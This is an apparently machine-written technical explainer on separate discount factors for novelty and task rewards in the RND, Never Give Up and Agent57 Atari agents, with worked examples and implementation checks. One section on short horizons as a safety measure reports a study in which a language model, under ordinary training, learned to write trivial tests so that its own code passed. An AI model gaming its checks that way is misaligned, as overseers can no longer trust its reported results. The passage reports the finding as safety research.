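# Separate discount factors for intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in RND, Never Give Up and Agent57

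## Task reward, novelty reward and how far ahead each one counts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In some tasks, reward is so rare that the agent almost never finds it this way. Designers then add a second reward, which the agent computes for itself whenever it encounters something new. The two rewards behave very differently, and it isn't obvious that an agent should plan equally far ahead for both.

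Three agents that play Atari video games handle this in different ways. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), from OpenAI and the University of Edinburgh, introduced RND. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, introduced the agent of the same name (NGU). *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), also from DeepMind, extended NGU into the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the usual Atari test suite.

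### States, returns and predicted values

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (on Atari, the screen), picks an action (a joystick move) and receives a reward (a change in the score). Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

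G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches one, the agent becomes "more far-sighted" (Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*).

A value function predicts the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. RND uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. NGU and Agent57 use forms of Q-learning, which learns Q and mostly takes the action with the highest predicted return.

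To train such a prediction on complete returns, the agent would have to wait for all the rewards to arrive. Most methods instead use bootstrapping, which replaces the rewards not yet seen with a predicted value. Suppose an action earns 1 point and the network predicts a return of 10 from the next state. With γ = 0.99, the training target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. If the network had predicted 9 for the action, training moves that prediction up towards 10.9. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the quantity to minimise as (r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a))², where s′ is the next state and π the policy. Because the target depends on γ, each learned value is tied to one horizon, so an agent that must look 100 steps ahead for one reward and 1,000 steps ahead for another needs two predictions.

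### Why designers add a novelty bonus

Bootstrapping propagates the value of a reward backwards, from the state where it arrives to the states that lead there. If no reward ever arrives, all targets stay near zero, all actions have similar estimated values, and the agent keeps moving more or less at random.

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game of traps, keys and locked rooms, is the standard example of sparse rewards. Even under perfect play, its rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues noted that an agent pressing buttons at random needs, on average, a few hundred thousand steps to reach the first room's key and a few million to leave that room. They also noted that agents with no special exploration method reliably reach about 2,500 points, so the game is not purely a test of exploration. *Pitfall!* is harder, and neither RND nor plain PPO found a single positive reward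 in it. Making the actions more random doesn't scale because, according to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, the number of steps such methods need grows exponentially with the number of states.

So designers pay the agent for novelty. The reward that the task supplies is the extrinsic reward, and the reward that the agent generates is the intrinsic reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the usual way to combine them:

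r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The curiosity weight β sets how much the novelty reward counts relative to the task reward. Designers train the agent on the task reward plus β times the novelty reward, but evaluate it on the task reward alone.

In a small world the agent can simply count its visits. A common bonus is 1/√n for a state on its nth visit, so the first visit pays 1 and the hundredth pays 0.1. Counting fails on a video screen, where almost no image ever recurs exactly, and the Atari agents estimate familiarity instead. RND uses the error of a network that learns to imitate another, fixed network. NGU and Agent57 combine that signal with a memory of what the agent has already visited in the current episode, meaning one play of the game from start to finish. Count-based bonuses have since reached language models: *Count Counts* (2025) adds one to the training of models that reason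 step by step. (A reader who moves between these papers should watch the symbols, because in that one γ stands for the weight on the bonus.)

Novelty reward arrives at nearly every step, while points may be absent for minutes. It also changes as the agent learns. A state that once earned a large bonus may later earn little, whereas a key in *Montezuma's Revenge* is always worth the same. Some bonuses also reward the wrong behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses two rewards for surprising observations, under which the best policy keeps a random display running although the agent learns nothing from it. This remains true as the discount factor approaches one, so a longer horizon doesn't fix a badly chosen bonus.

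### The discount factor and the effective horizon

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). An agent that earns one point per step forever therefore has the same return as if it counted the first 1/(1−γ) steps in full and ignored the rest. The sum 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead count.

| γ | Effective horizon | In Atari play | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
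| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | about 7 seconds | 0.00004 |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | about 22 seconds | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | about 67 seconds | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | about 11 minutes | 0.90 |

The times assume that the game runs at 60 frames per second and that the agent repeats each action for four frames, as all three agents do, which makes 15 decisions per second. A small change in γ can have a large effect. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the weight of a reward about a minute away from almost nothing to more than a third of its full value.

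Episode length matters too. Burda and colleagues cut episodes off at 18,000 frames (4,500 decisions, or five minutes), so a horizon of 10,000 steps would have been longer than any episode. NGU and Agent57 episodes can last up to 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, and a reward exactly at the horizon has a weight of about 0.37. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. If ε is 5 per cent, γ = 0.99 gives 299 steps, or about 20 seconds of Atari. A designer who wants rewards to be negligible beyond some point should therefore allow for roughly three times the effective horizon.

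The time covered by a horizon measured in steps also depends on how long each step lasts. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), which is about controlling a type of rocket engine, sets the horizon in physical time and derives the discount from it with γ = 1 − Δt/T, where Δt is the duration of a step and T the desired horizon. By this rule, if an Atari agent's actions each last eight frames instead of four, γ has to drop from 0.999 to 0.998 to keep a horizon of 67 seconds.

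Setting γ very high makes learning harder. Distant outcomes depend on many chance events, so returns over a long horizon vary a great deal, and many more actions could have contributed to them. Discounting reduces that variance, but *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it also biases the objective, so the agent learns to solve a slightly different problem. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) likewise treats γ as affecting the stability of learning as well as specifying what the agent should value.

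The choice of discount factor γ can change what the agent does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which the agent chooses between two branches. The right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of 50γ − 50γ². This return is close to zero when γ is near 0, because the agent barely counts the gain, and when γ is near 1, because the loss cancels the gain. The agent goes right only at intermediate values of γ.

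### One discount per reward, or one per policy

RND attaches a discount to each reward stream, that is, to the sequence of rewards of one kind. Write e_t for the extrinsic and i_t for the intrinsic reward at step t. Leaving constant weights aside, the RND agent maximises

Σ γ_E^t · e_t + Σ γ_I^t · i_t

with γ_E = 0.999 and γ_I = 0.99 in the standard settings. One policy looks about 1,000 steps ahead for points and about 100 steps ahead for novelty, both at once.

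NGU and Agent57 train a family of 32 policies. Each policy j has its own curiosity weight β_j and its own discount γ_j, and maximises

Σ γ_j^t · (e_t + β_j · i_t)

Here each policy applies a single discount factor to both reward streams. Novelty reward 500 steps away shrinks by the same factor as task reward 500 steps away, so no policy can have a short horizon for novelty and a long one for the task. Across the family, the policy with no novelty reward has the longest horizon and the one that weights novelty most has the shortest.

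| Agent | Year | Learning method | Where the discount attaches | Who chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RND | 2018 | PPO | To each reward stream: 0.999 extrinsic, 0.99 intrinsic | The designers, once |
| NGU | 2020 | Q-learning with one network for the summed reward | To each policy: 0.997 down to 0.99 | The designers, who give the policies equal shares of play |
| Agent57 | 2020 | Q-learning with separate extrinsic and intrinsic networks | To each policy: 0.9999 down to 0.99 | The designers fix the list, and a bandit algorithm picks from it for each episode |

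Neither NGU nor Agent57 gives each reward stream its own discount, although the lists of settings in both papers make it look that way, with one line for "Discount r^i" (0.99) and another for "Discount r^e" (0.997). In NGU, each actor (a copy of the agent that plays and collects experience) stores the summed reward with a single γ_i. Agent57's list repeats the same two numbers even though its policies use discounts as high as 0.9999.

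Agent57's two networks are the other source of confusion, since they look like RND's two value estimates. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues proved that, in the idealised case, training them separately leads to the same behaviour as training one network on the mixed reward, and the proof needs a shared discount. Let P stand for the average over what happens next. One update turns the extrinsic prediction Q_e into e + γPQ_e and the intrinsic prediction Q_i into i + γPQ_i. Add them with weight β and the result is

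(e + βi) + γP(Q_e + βQ_i)

which is the ordinary update for the mixed reward. With two different discounts, γ no longer factors out and the last step fails. So the split in Agent57 is there to help the networks cope with rewards of different scale and noisiness, and it leaves the horizon alone.

Separate estimates and separate discounts are also independent choices in later work. *Adventurer* (2025) fits one advantage function to each reward stream to allow flexible adjustment of the bonus. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on language models, discounts the extrinsic reward for a correct answer but not the intrinsic reward for correct formatting, whereas RND discounts the intrinsic reward more heavily.

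### Short horizons as a safety measure

Horizon matters for safety because a long one gives an agent reason to take early steps that are rewarded only later, and its designers may not want or recognise some of those steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied the extreme remedy of training each action only on its immediate reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0. In one of their tests, a language model first wrote test cases and then the code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests. Short-sighted training did not, and there an overseer supplied the foresight by judging each step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists a limited planning horizon among the ways to restrain what a system optimises for. In principle, the limit could apply to curiosity alone. An agent with a short horizon for novelty and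 a long one for its task might have no reason to make long plans just to gain information. At γ_I = 0.99, a bonus one minute of play away has a weight of about 0.0001, against 0.41 at 0.999. But γ_I = 0.99 still gives a horizon of about 100 steps, much longer than one, and Farquhar and colleagues caution that even one-step training only removes an incentive. An agent trained that way can still behave in far-sighted ways, and it may perform worse.

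For RND, Burda and colleagues raised γ_E because earlier successes on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which relied on expert demonstrations, had used a high discount factor to anticipate distant rewards. They kept γ_I at 0.99 because raising it as well made the scores worse. The NGU paper argued that exploratory policies can use a lower discount factor because the bonus is dense and its values span a small range, while the policy that plays for points should come as close as possible to maximising the undiscounted score. Agent57 went up to 0.9999 for games like *Skiing*, where the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run. In *Agent57*, a post on DeepMind's website, Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020) explained that the agent doesn't use such a long horizon everywhere because, on other games, too much weight on the future can make learning slow and unstable.

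## Giving each reward its own value estimate and discount: RND

RND combines a way of measuring novelty with a way of learning from two reward streams, and designers can use either without the other. The original design has two value heads, which are network outputs that each predict the discounted sum of one reward stream, and it gives each head its own discount. The agent in *When should agents explore?* (2021) also has a separate value head for the RND bonus, but it discounts both streams at 0.997. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) describes an agent that adds the bonus to the task reward and estimates the value of the total with a single discount.

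### The novelty bonus

Two neural networks produce the bonus, and both turn a screen image into a list of numbers. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent encounters. The bonus is the predictor's squared error on the screen that follows the action:

i_t = ‖f̂(s_{t+1}) − f(s_{t+1})‖²

The target's output has no meaning of its own. The method works because a network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so the error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks with repeated visits. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In this experiment, ordinary gradient training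 did not teach the predictor to copy the target perfectly on every possible input, which would have removed the error that signals novelty.

A bonus for failing to predict the next screen can keep an agent watching a random display. RND avoids this because its prediction target depends only on the screen the agent is seeing. Burda and colleagues tested the difference by having the predictor forecast features of the next screen from the current screen and action, and changing nothing else. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, that agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could never predict which room it would be in when it was near the boundary. Its mean score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND.

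A frozen target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, and on badly scaled images its output may hardly vary from one screen to the next. Burda and colleagues therefore normalized the inputs to the target and predictor, but not those to the policy network. They subtracted a running mean from each input dimension, divided by a running standard deviation and clipped the result to between −5 and 5. An agent acting at random supplies the first statistics before training begins. CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning implementations, uses 50 rollouts of random play for this, as the original code does. A rollout is a run of consecutive steps the agent collects between updates.

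### One round of training

In the standard settings, 128 copies of the game run in parallel for 128 steps each. The agent then learns from this batch as follows:

1. Compute the bonus i_t for every step, and clip the extrinsic reward e_t to between −1 and 1.
2. Divide the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of intrinsic returns.
3. Compute returns and advantages for the extrinsic stream with γ_E, and separately for the intrinsic stream with γ_I.
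4. Combine the advantages: A = 2·A_E + 1·A_I.
5. Update the policy with PPO, using the combined advantage, and train each value head on its own returns.
6. Train the predictor on the new screens, which lowers the bonus for similar screens in future.

The calculation in step 3 has the same form for both streams. Let r stand for the reward in one stream, and V and γ for that stream's value head and discount:

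δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + γλ·A_{t+1}

The error δ_t measures how much better a step turned out than the head predicted. The advantage is the sum of the errors from this step onward, with λ = 0.95 making later errors count less. The code computes the advantages backwards from the end of the rollout, then adds V(s_t) to each one to get the return, which is the head's training target.

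In step 5, PPO limits each change to the policy with a clipped objective. With RND's settings, the objective stops improving once an action's probability has moved 10 per cent in the favoured direction within one round. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) describes the clipped objective as simpler than the method it replaced.

The pseudocode in the RND paper adds the two advantages without coefficients, which appear only in the list of settings (2 for extrinsic, 1 for intrinsic). Implementing the pseudocode alone therefore gives novelty twice its intended relative weight. Some code also rescales the combined advantage to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the PPO update, so only the ratio of the coefficients matters. The best ratio varies by game. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* notes that too much curiosity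 can make an agent perform worse than one trained on task reward alone, and proposes a method that adjusts the weight automatically.

In step 6, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on a random quarter of the batch because they were running 128 copies of the game, up from 32 in their first experiments. Training on the full batch would have given the predictor four times as much data per update, and the bonus would have faded before the policy could learn from it.

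### Why two discounts need two value heads

A return is a sum of rewards, so it splits exactly into an extrinsic and an intrinsic part. The same holds for expected returns, so V = V_E + V_I, or 2V_E + V_I with RND's coefficients of 2 for extrinsic and 1 for intrinsic rewards. If both returns use the same discount and end at game over, a single value head can learn the sum directly.

A single value head can't handle two different discounts, because the correct bootstrap target depends on how the next state's value divides between the two reward streams. Suppose the head predicts 10 for the next state. If all of that is future task reward, discounted at 0.999, it contributes 9.99 to the current state's target. If all of it is future novelty reward, discounted at 0.99, it contributes 9.90. The prediction is 10 in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine the target. The gap is small at one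 step, but it compounds. Over 500 steps, a task reward keeps 61 per cent of its value and a novelty reward less than 1 per cent.

The same problem is worse if one stream stops at game over and the other continues. The 10 then contributes nothing if its stream stops and 9.90 if it continues.

When Burda and colleagues set both discounts to 0.99 and ended both reward streams at game over, one value head did slightly better than two. They had expected two heads to help even with identical settings, because each head would get its own training signal and the extrinsic head wouldn't have to track a bonus that keeps changing. On this evidence, a designer who wants the same horizon and the same treatment of game over for both rewards has little reason to add a second head.

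### What happens at game over

RND stops summing extrinsic rewards (game points) when an episode ends, as most agents do with all rewards. Its intrinsic return, the discounted sum of novelty rewards, is non-episodic, meaning that the sum continues into the next episode.

Burda and colleagues explained the choice of a non-episodic return with a player called Alice, who attempts a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably die trying, but her curiosity will be well rewarded if she succeeds. If death set all her future reward to zero, she might become too cautious to try. Under a non-episodic return, the only penalty for dying is the time she actually loses replaying the familiar opening of the game. They also cited earlier work arguing that an episodic bonus can leak information about the task. An agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies learns to stay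 alive, which is a large part of playing well in many games.

The argument doesn't apply to points. Suppose a game offers 1 point after 200 steps, and the agent can then die at once and start again. With a non-episodic extrinsic return and γ_E = 0.999, the discounted return at the start of the game is about 4.5 for repeating this forever, compared with 0.82 for collecting the point once. The agent might keep repeating the loop and never look for anything else. The novelty bonus is harder to exploit this way because it shrinks each time the agent comes back.

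In experiments without any task reward, non-episodic agents found more rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* and scored more points than episodic ones. When Burda and colleagues added the task reward, with both discounts at 0.99, the non-episodic bonus still led to more rooms, but mean scores were about the same. They thought the task reward probably preserved useful behaviour in both cases. These results are fairly good evidence that a non-episodic bonus widens exploration, but only weak evidence that it raises scores.

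Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggested that these states keep earning a bonus because they remain rare in the agent's experience. The non-episodic return may also contribute, since the agent loses little future novelty by dying. Because this return continues past game over, only γ_I limits how far ahead novelty counts.

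### A worked example

Suppose the agent takes three steps, and on the third it picks up a key and dies. The bonuses below are already normalised, and the last column shows the first screen of the new game.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | New game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extrinsic reward e | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Intrinsic reward i | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| V_E | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | ignored |
| V_I | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

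It is easiest to start with λ = 1, where the advantage is just the observed return minus the prediction. The extrinsic return from step 0 stops at game over:

R_E = 0 + 0.999 × 0 + 0.999² × 1 = 0.998

The intrinsic return carries on, so it includes the predicted novelty of the new game:

R_I = 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.99² × 0.1 + 0.99³ × 4.0 = 4.677

The advantages are A_E = 0.998 − 0.6 = 0.398 and A_I = 4.677 − 5.0 = −0.323. The combined advantage is 2 × 0.398 − 0.323 = 0.473. It is positive because the reward for the key outweighs the lower-than-predicted novelty reward, so PPO makes the first action more likely.

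If the code wrongly cut the intrinsic return at game over, R_I would be 0.796. With the same prediction of 5.0, A_I would be −4.204 and the combined advantage −3.408. PPO would then make the action that led to the key less likely. The intrinsic head would eventually learn lower predictions, which would weaken this effect, but the agent would still have a reason to avoid anything that might kill it.

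With the standard λ = 0.95, the two advantages at step 0 are 0.374 and −0.274, and the combined advantage is 0.474. An implementer can test the advantage code against these numbers.

### Most of the horizon is in the value heads

The advantage formula weights an error k steps ahead by (γλ)^k. These weights add up to 1/(1−γλ), which is about 17 steps for γ = 0.99 and 20 steps for γ = 0.999. The effective horizons of the two discount factors differ by a factor of ten, but the advantage estimates reach almost equally far ahead. The rest of the difference must come from the value heads' learned predictions.

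A task reward 200 steps away lies outside the 128-step rollout, so it can affect the current action only through V_E. A well-trained extrinsic head discounts it to 0.82 of its size with γ_E = 0.999, and to 0.13 with γ_E = 0.99. An untrained head gives it no value with either setting. A high γ_E therefore has little effect until the agent has found the reward several times and many updates have carried its value backwards, about 20 steps at a time.

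Short tests can also miss a wrong discount. In the worked example, swapping the two discounts changes the combined advantage only from 0.474 to 0.545. To find out how far ahead an agent looks, one can examine each head's predictions at known distances from a reward.

### How γ_I can change the size of the bonus

Step 2 of the procedure divides the bonus by the standard deviation of intrinsic returns, and those returns depend on a discount factor. At that point the future bonuses haven't arrived, so implementations keep a discounted sum of past ones as a stand-in:

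u_t = γ·u_{t−1} + i_t

RND then divides each bonus by the running standard deviation of u. A higher γ makes u more variable, so each bonus comes out smaller. If bonuses varied independently from step to step, the standard deviation of u would be 1/√(1−γ²) times that of a single bonus, or 7.1 times at γ = 0.99 and 22.4 times at 0.999. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would therefore shrink every bonus by a factor of about 3. If bonuses rose and fell slowly, over thousands of steps, the factor would approach 10.

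The discount used in the running sum matters for experiments that vary γ_I, including the one in which a higher γ_I lowered RND's scores. If the running sum uses γ_I, changing it alters both the horizon for novelty and the weight of each bonus relative to the task reward. Fixing the discount in the running sum doesn't fully separate the two effects, because a steady bonus then sums to ten times as much over the longer horizon. The safest course is to run the comparison with both γ_I and a fixed discount in the running sum, and to record the average normalised bonus.

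Implementations differ in which discount they use for the running sum. *Memory for Suprised driven Exploration Classic Control*, a tutorial with a working version of RND, uses γ_I. The code for *Dynamic Bottleneck*, an exploration method from 2021, has only one discount, which it uses for both the running sum and the returns. It never resets the sum at game over. In OpenAI's released RND code, the relevant discount is the one passed to the filter for intrinsic rewards. The training command in that code's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, sets only the extrinsic discount, to 0.999.

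PyTorch's *RNDTransform* avoids this problem by dividing the bonus by the running standard deviation of the bonus itself, so γ_I doesn't affect its size. It then clips the result at 5. By the calculation above, however, bonuses scaled this way could be about seven times larger than RND's at γ_I = 0.99, and the coefficients 2 and 1 would no longer give the same balance. Unity's toolkit for training game characters gives each reward signal its own strength and discount, which suits a two-discount design. But Unity's *Random Network Distillation for Torch* added the bonus without normalisation, so the user has to find a suitable strength for each game.

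### Implementation errors and how to find them

Few of these errors crash the program. The agent still trains, explores a little and earns some points, so inspecting the value heads is a better way to find the errors than checking the score.

| Error | How it shows | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped discounts | V_E stays near zero until a reward is close | Place a single reward of 1 at a distance of 500 steps. V_E should approach 0.61; with the swap it approaches 0.007 |
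| Intrinsic return reset at game over | V_I drops before likely deaths, and the agent avoids risky passages | V_I on the last screen of a game should be near the final bonus plus 0.99 times V_I on the first screen of the next |
| Extrinsic return continued past game over | Short games in which the agent collects the same early reward and dies | V_E just before a certain death should be near the final reward alone |
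| One head trained on the mixed reward | Predicted values are well above zero before the agent has scored anything | Set the bonus to zero under a fixed policy. V_E should not move, and V_I should fall to zero |
| Target network left trainable | The bonus collapses everywhere, including on new screens | The target's output for a stored screen should never change |
| Running sum taken over game copies instead of time | The bonus has the wrong scale | Feed in artificial bonuses, as described below |

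The last error was in CleanRL, a widely used library. A user reported that its code summed bonuses across parallel copies of the game instead of over time. OpenAI's code stores bonuses with one row per copy and transposes the table before looping over it. CleanRL's table already had one row per time step, so the same transpose made the loop run over copies. The user thought the error made little difference, since the agent needs only a rough scale. *Memory for Suprised driven Exploration Classic Control* contains the same transpose. A test can detect the error by giving one copy of the game a constant bonus of 1 and all the others 0. With γ = 0.99, the correct sum for that copy climbs towards 100, but with eight copies and the faulty loop, no sum gets above about 13.

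That tutorial also has two heads and two discount settings, but it sets both discounts to 0.99, so anyone who copies it gets the same horizon for both rewards.

Final scores can't show whether an implementation is correct. CleanRL reports 7,100 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single run, while the original average was 8,152 over three runs. Either a bug or random variation between runs could explain the gap.

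## Choosing the two discount factors

RND's standard values, γ_E = 0.999 for extrinsic rewards and γ_I = 0.99 for intrinsic rewards, are based on a few experiments with a single game. The evidence for a long extrinsic horizon is fairly good, but the evidence for a short intrinsic horizon is weaker, and some results suggest a longer one.

### The discount experiments

Burda and colleagues compared discount factors on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in runs that mostly lasted 1.97 billion frames. They first trained agents on the novelty bonus alone. With a non-episodic return, agents with γ_I = 0.999 found more rooms than agents with γ_I = 0.99, and one run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Four of the five runs at γ_I = 0.999 had a best score of 6,700 points, although the agents were never rewarded for points.

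They then trained agents on both rewards and measured the score.

| Rewards in training | γ_E | γ_I | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty only | none | 0.99 | Fewer rooms |
| Novelty only | none | 0.999 | More rooms, 21 in one run |
| Both | 0.99 | 0.99 | Lower score |
| Both | 0.999 | 0.99 | Much higher score |
| Both | 0.999 | 0.999 | Score falls again |

Burda and colleagues reported an average of about 11,500 points for the best setting in the draft they submitted to ICLR 2019, a record at the time. They discussed no results for the remaining combination, a short horizon for points and a long one for novelty.

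"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also notes, without explaining why, that the last row conflicts with the novelty-only runs, where raising γ_I had not significantly affected performance. The balance between the rewards may explain the conflict. Changing γ_I alters the total novelty return and, in some implementations, the size of each bonus. This change in scale should matter little when novelty is the only reward, but an agent that also receives extrinsic reward may start to neglect it. If so, the score dropped because novelty had the wrong weight, and a longer horizon for novelty might be harmless once the coefficients are adjusted.

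### How far to trust these results

The same doubt applies to γ_E, and Burda and colleagues raise it in a passage of the ICLR draft that the later version leaves out. A higher γ_E makes the agent more far-sighted but also increases the weight of task reward in the return. They wrote that they would need an extensive sweep of γ_E and both reward weights to separate the two effects. A point 100 steps away counts for 0.37 at γ_E = 0.99 and 0.90 at 0.999. Raising the task coefficient from 2 to about 5 would have the same effect on that point. For a point 300 steps away, the coefficient would have to be about 30, so no single coefficient can reproduce the effect of a longer horizon at every distance. On a game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart, extra weight seems unlikely to account for the whole gain.

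A second comparison in the draft also supports the higher γ_E. Averaged over five runs, both a convolutional network, which receives only the most recent frames, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, scored higher with γ_E = 0.999 than with 0.99. The γ_E result is therefore less likely to be due to luck than the γ_I result, which has no such second comparison.

Five runs is a small number for this game. When Burda and colleagues repeated the best setting with ten new random seeds (the numbers that make one run differ from another), the results differed greatly from their earlier one. They attributed this to the game's either-or choices, such as going left or right from the first room, which produce many outlying scores. They said differences between the earlier code and the released version may also have contributed, and they advised others to compare against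 the newer runs. Selection may also have contributed, because the best of several averages, each taken over a few runs, is usually partly due to luck.

The discrepancy also reversed the conclusion about which network was better. In the draft, the convolutional network scored 11,347 and the recurrent one 8,152, but in the newer runs the recurrent network did better at every scale of training. Individual runs also differ a great deal even when the discounts are held fixed. With 1,024 parallel games, the recurrent agent averaged 10,070 points, while one run averaged 14,415.

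Neither the second value head nor the non-episodic novelty return clearly raised the score by itself. The remaining evidence that separate discounts raise scores is that increasing γ_I from 0.99 to 0.999, with γ_E held at 0.999, lowered the score. Without that drop, a designer could use 0.999 for both rewards.

### What the benchmark scores add

Burda and colleagues finished by comparing RND with plain PPO on six games, averaging three runs per agent.

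| Game | RND | PPO without a bonus | Average human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the discount, because both agents used γ_E = 0.999 and RND added the bonus, the second value head and the non-episodic novelty return all at once. The table shows that a long horizon for extrinsic rewards isn't enough by itself, since plain PPO had one and still scored about what agents without special exploration methods usually reach on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The two discounts also don't make up for a poor bonus, since the agent that predicted the next screen used the same pair as RND and scored only 400.

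### Reasons for a short or a long novelty horizon

Novelty rewards are so frequent that an agent seldom has to look far ahead to find one. An agent with a short horizon can still explore beyond its immediate surroundings. Burda and colleagues described the bonuses as stepping-stones to nearby novel states. Each one leads the agent a little further, so it can cross a whole level without planning to do so.

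The bonus also fades as the agent learns. With RND's settings, each update carries value back roughly 20 steps, so a bonus 1,000 steps away needs about 50 rounds of training to affect the current state's value estimate. The predictor trains in every round, so the bonus may have largely disappeared by then. A long horizon therefore gives V_I a target that keeps changing, and it also adds variance, as any long horizon does.

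The argument for a longer intrinsic horizon is that, after exploring for a while, an agent has to cross familiar rooms, where the bonuses have faded, to reach unfamiliar ones. At γ_I = 0.99, novelty 300 steps away has to be about 20 times as large as novelty close at hand to be equally attractive. At 0.999, it has to be only 1.35 times as large. This is consistent with the novelty-only agents finding more rooms at 0.999. In agents that also receive task reward, points along the route may help draw the agent through familiar rooms, because V_E includes rewards many steps ahead. A long γ_I would then be more useful on routes without points.

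### The keys and doors of *Montezuma's Revenge*

RND was good at what Burda and colleagues called local exploration, which means exploring the consequences of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object or avoid it. They wrote that their method could not handle exploration that requires coordinated decisions over long periods.

Their example is the end of the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, and opening a door uses up the key. The agent must enter a room behind two locked doors, so it has to arrive with two keys. To save them, it must leave two easier doors shut, even though opening those doors would earn points immediately. The novelty reward for saving the keys would have to outweigh the points lost. It didn't, and the agent only rarely found the right strategy by chance.

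As a rough example, suppose each easy door gives the maximum clipped reward of 1 and the final room is 1,000 steps away. With a task coefficient of 2, an agent that leaves two doors shut loses about 4 units of return. To make up for that loss, the novelty reward in the final room would have to total about 93,000 units at γ_I = 0.99, but only about 11 at γ_I = 0.999.

A higher γ_I wouldn't by itself solve this, because V_I can't learn the room's value until the agent has been there, and by then the bonus has started to shrink. If finishing the level leads to more points, V_E has a long enough horizon to include them, but it also can't learn their value until the agent has reached them once.

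### What later designers chose

Later agents have often kept RND's separate value predictions but not its separate discounts. The agent in *When should agents explore?* switches within an episode between pursuing points and pursuing novelty, and discounts both rewards at 0.997. Since it follows one value head at a time, it never adds the two predictions together, and a different discount for novelty would have been easy to include. The experiments covered seven Atari games with three runs each but didn't vary the novelty discount, so they don't show whether 0.997 was better or worse than 0.99. The paper also describes a mode in which the agent pursued points with a much shorter horizon (γ = 0.97, or about 33 steps) to vary its behaviour, but reports no conclusive results.

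Two more recent projects also keep the two reward streams separate. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), a successor to RND, computes returns and advantages separately for each reward. Its pseudocode then adds the two returns and labels the sum an advantage, so an implementer should add the two advantages instead. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training teams of agents, includes an RND agent that sums two independently computed advantages. Either design could use a second discount factor with a one-line change.

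Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, kept γ_I = 0.99 and found a drawback of short horizons that the RND experiments could not have shown. They wanted a novelty bonus that leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. An earlier method achieves this by giving the bonus during the episode and cancelling it with a penalty at the end. The penalty must offset the discounting in between, so a bonus of 1 received N steps earlier requires a penalty of 1/γ^N.

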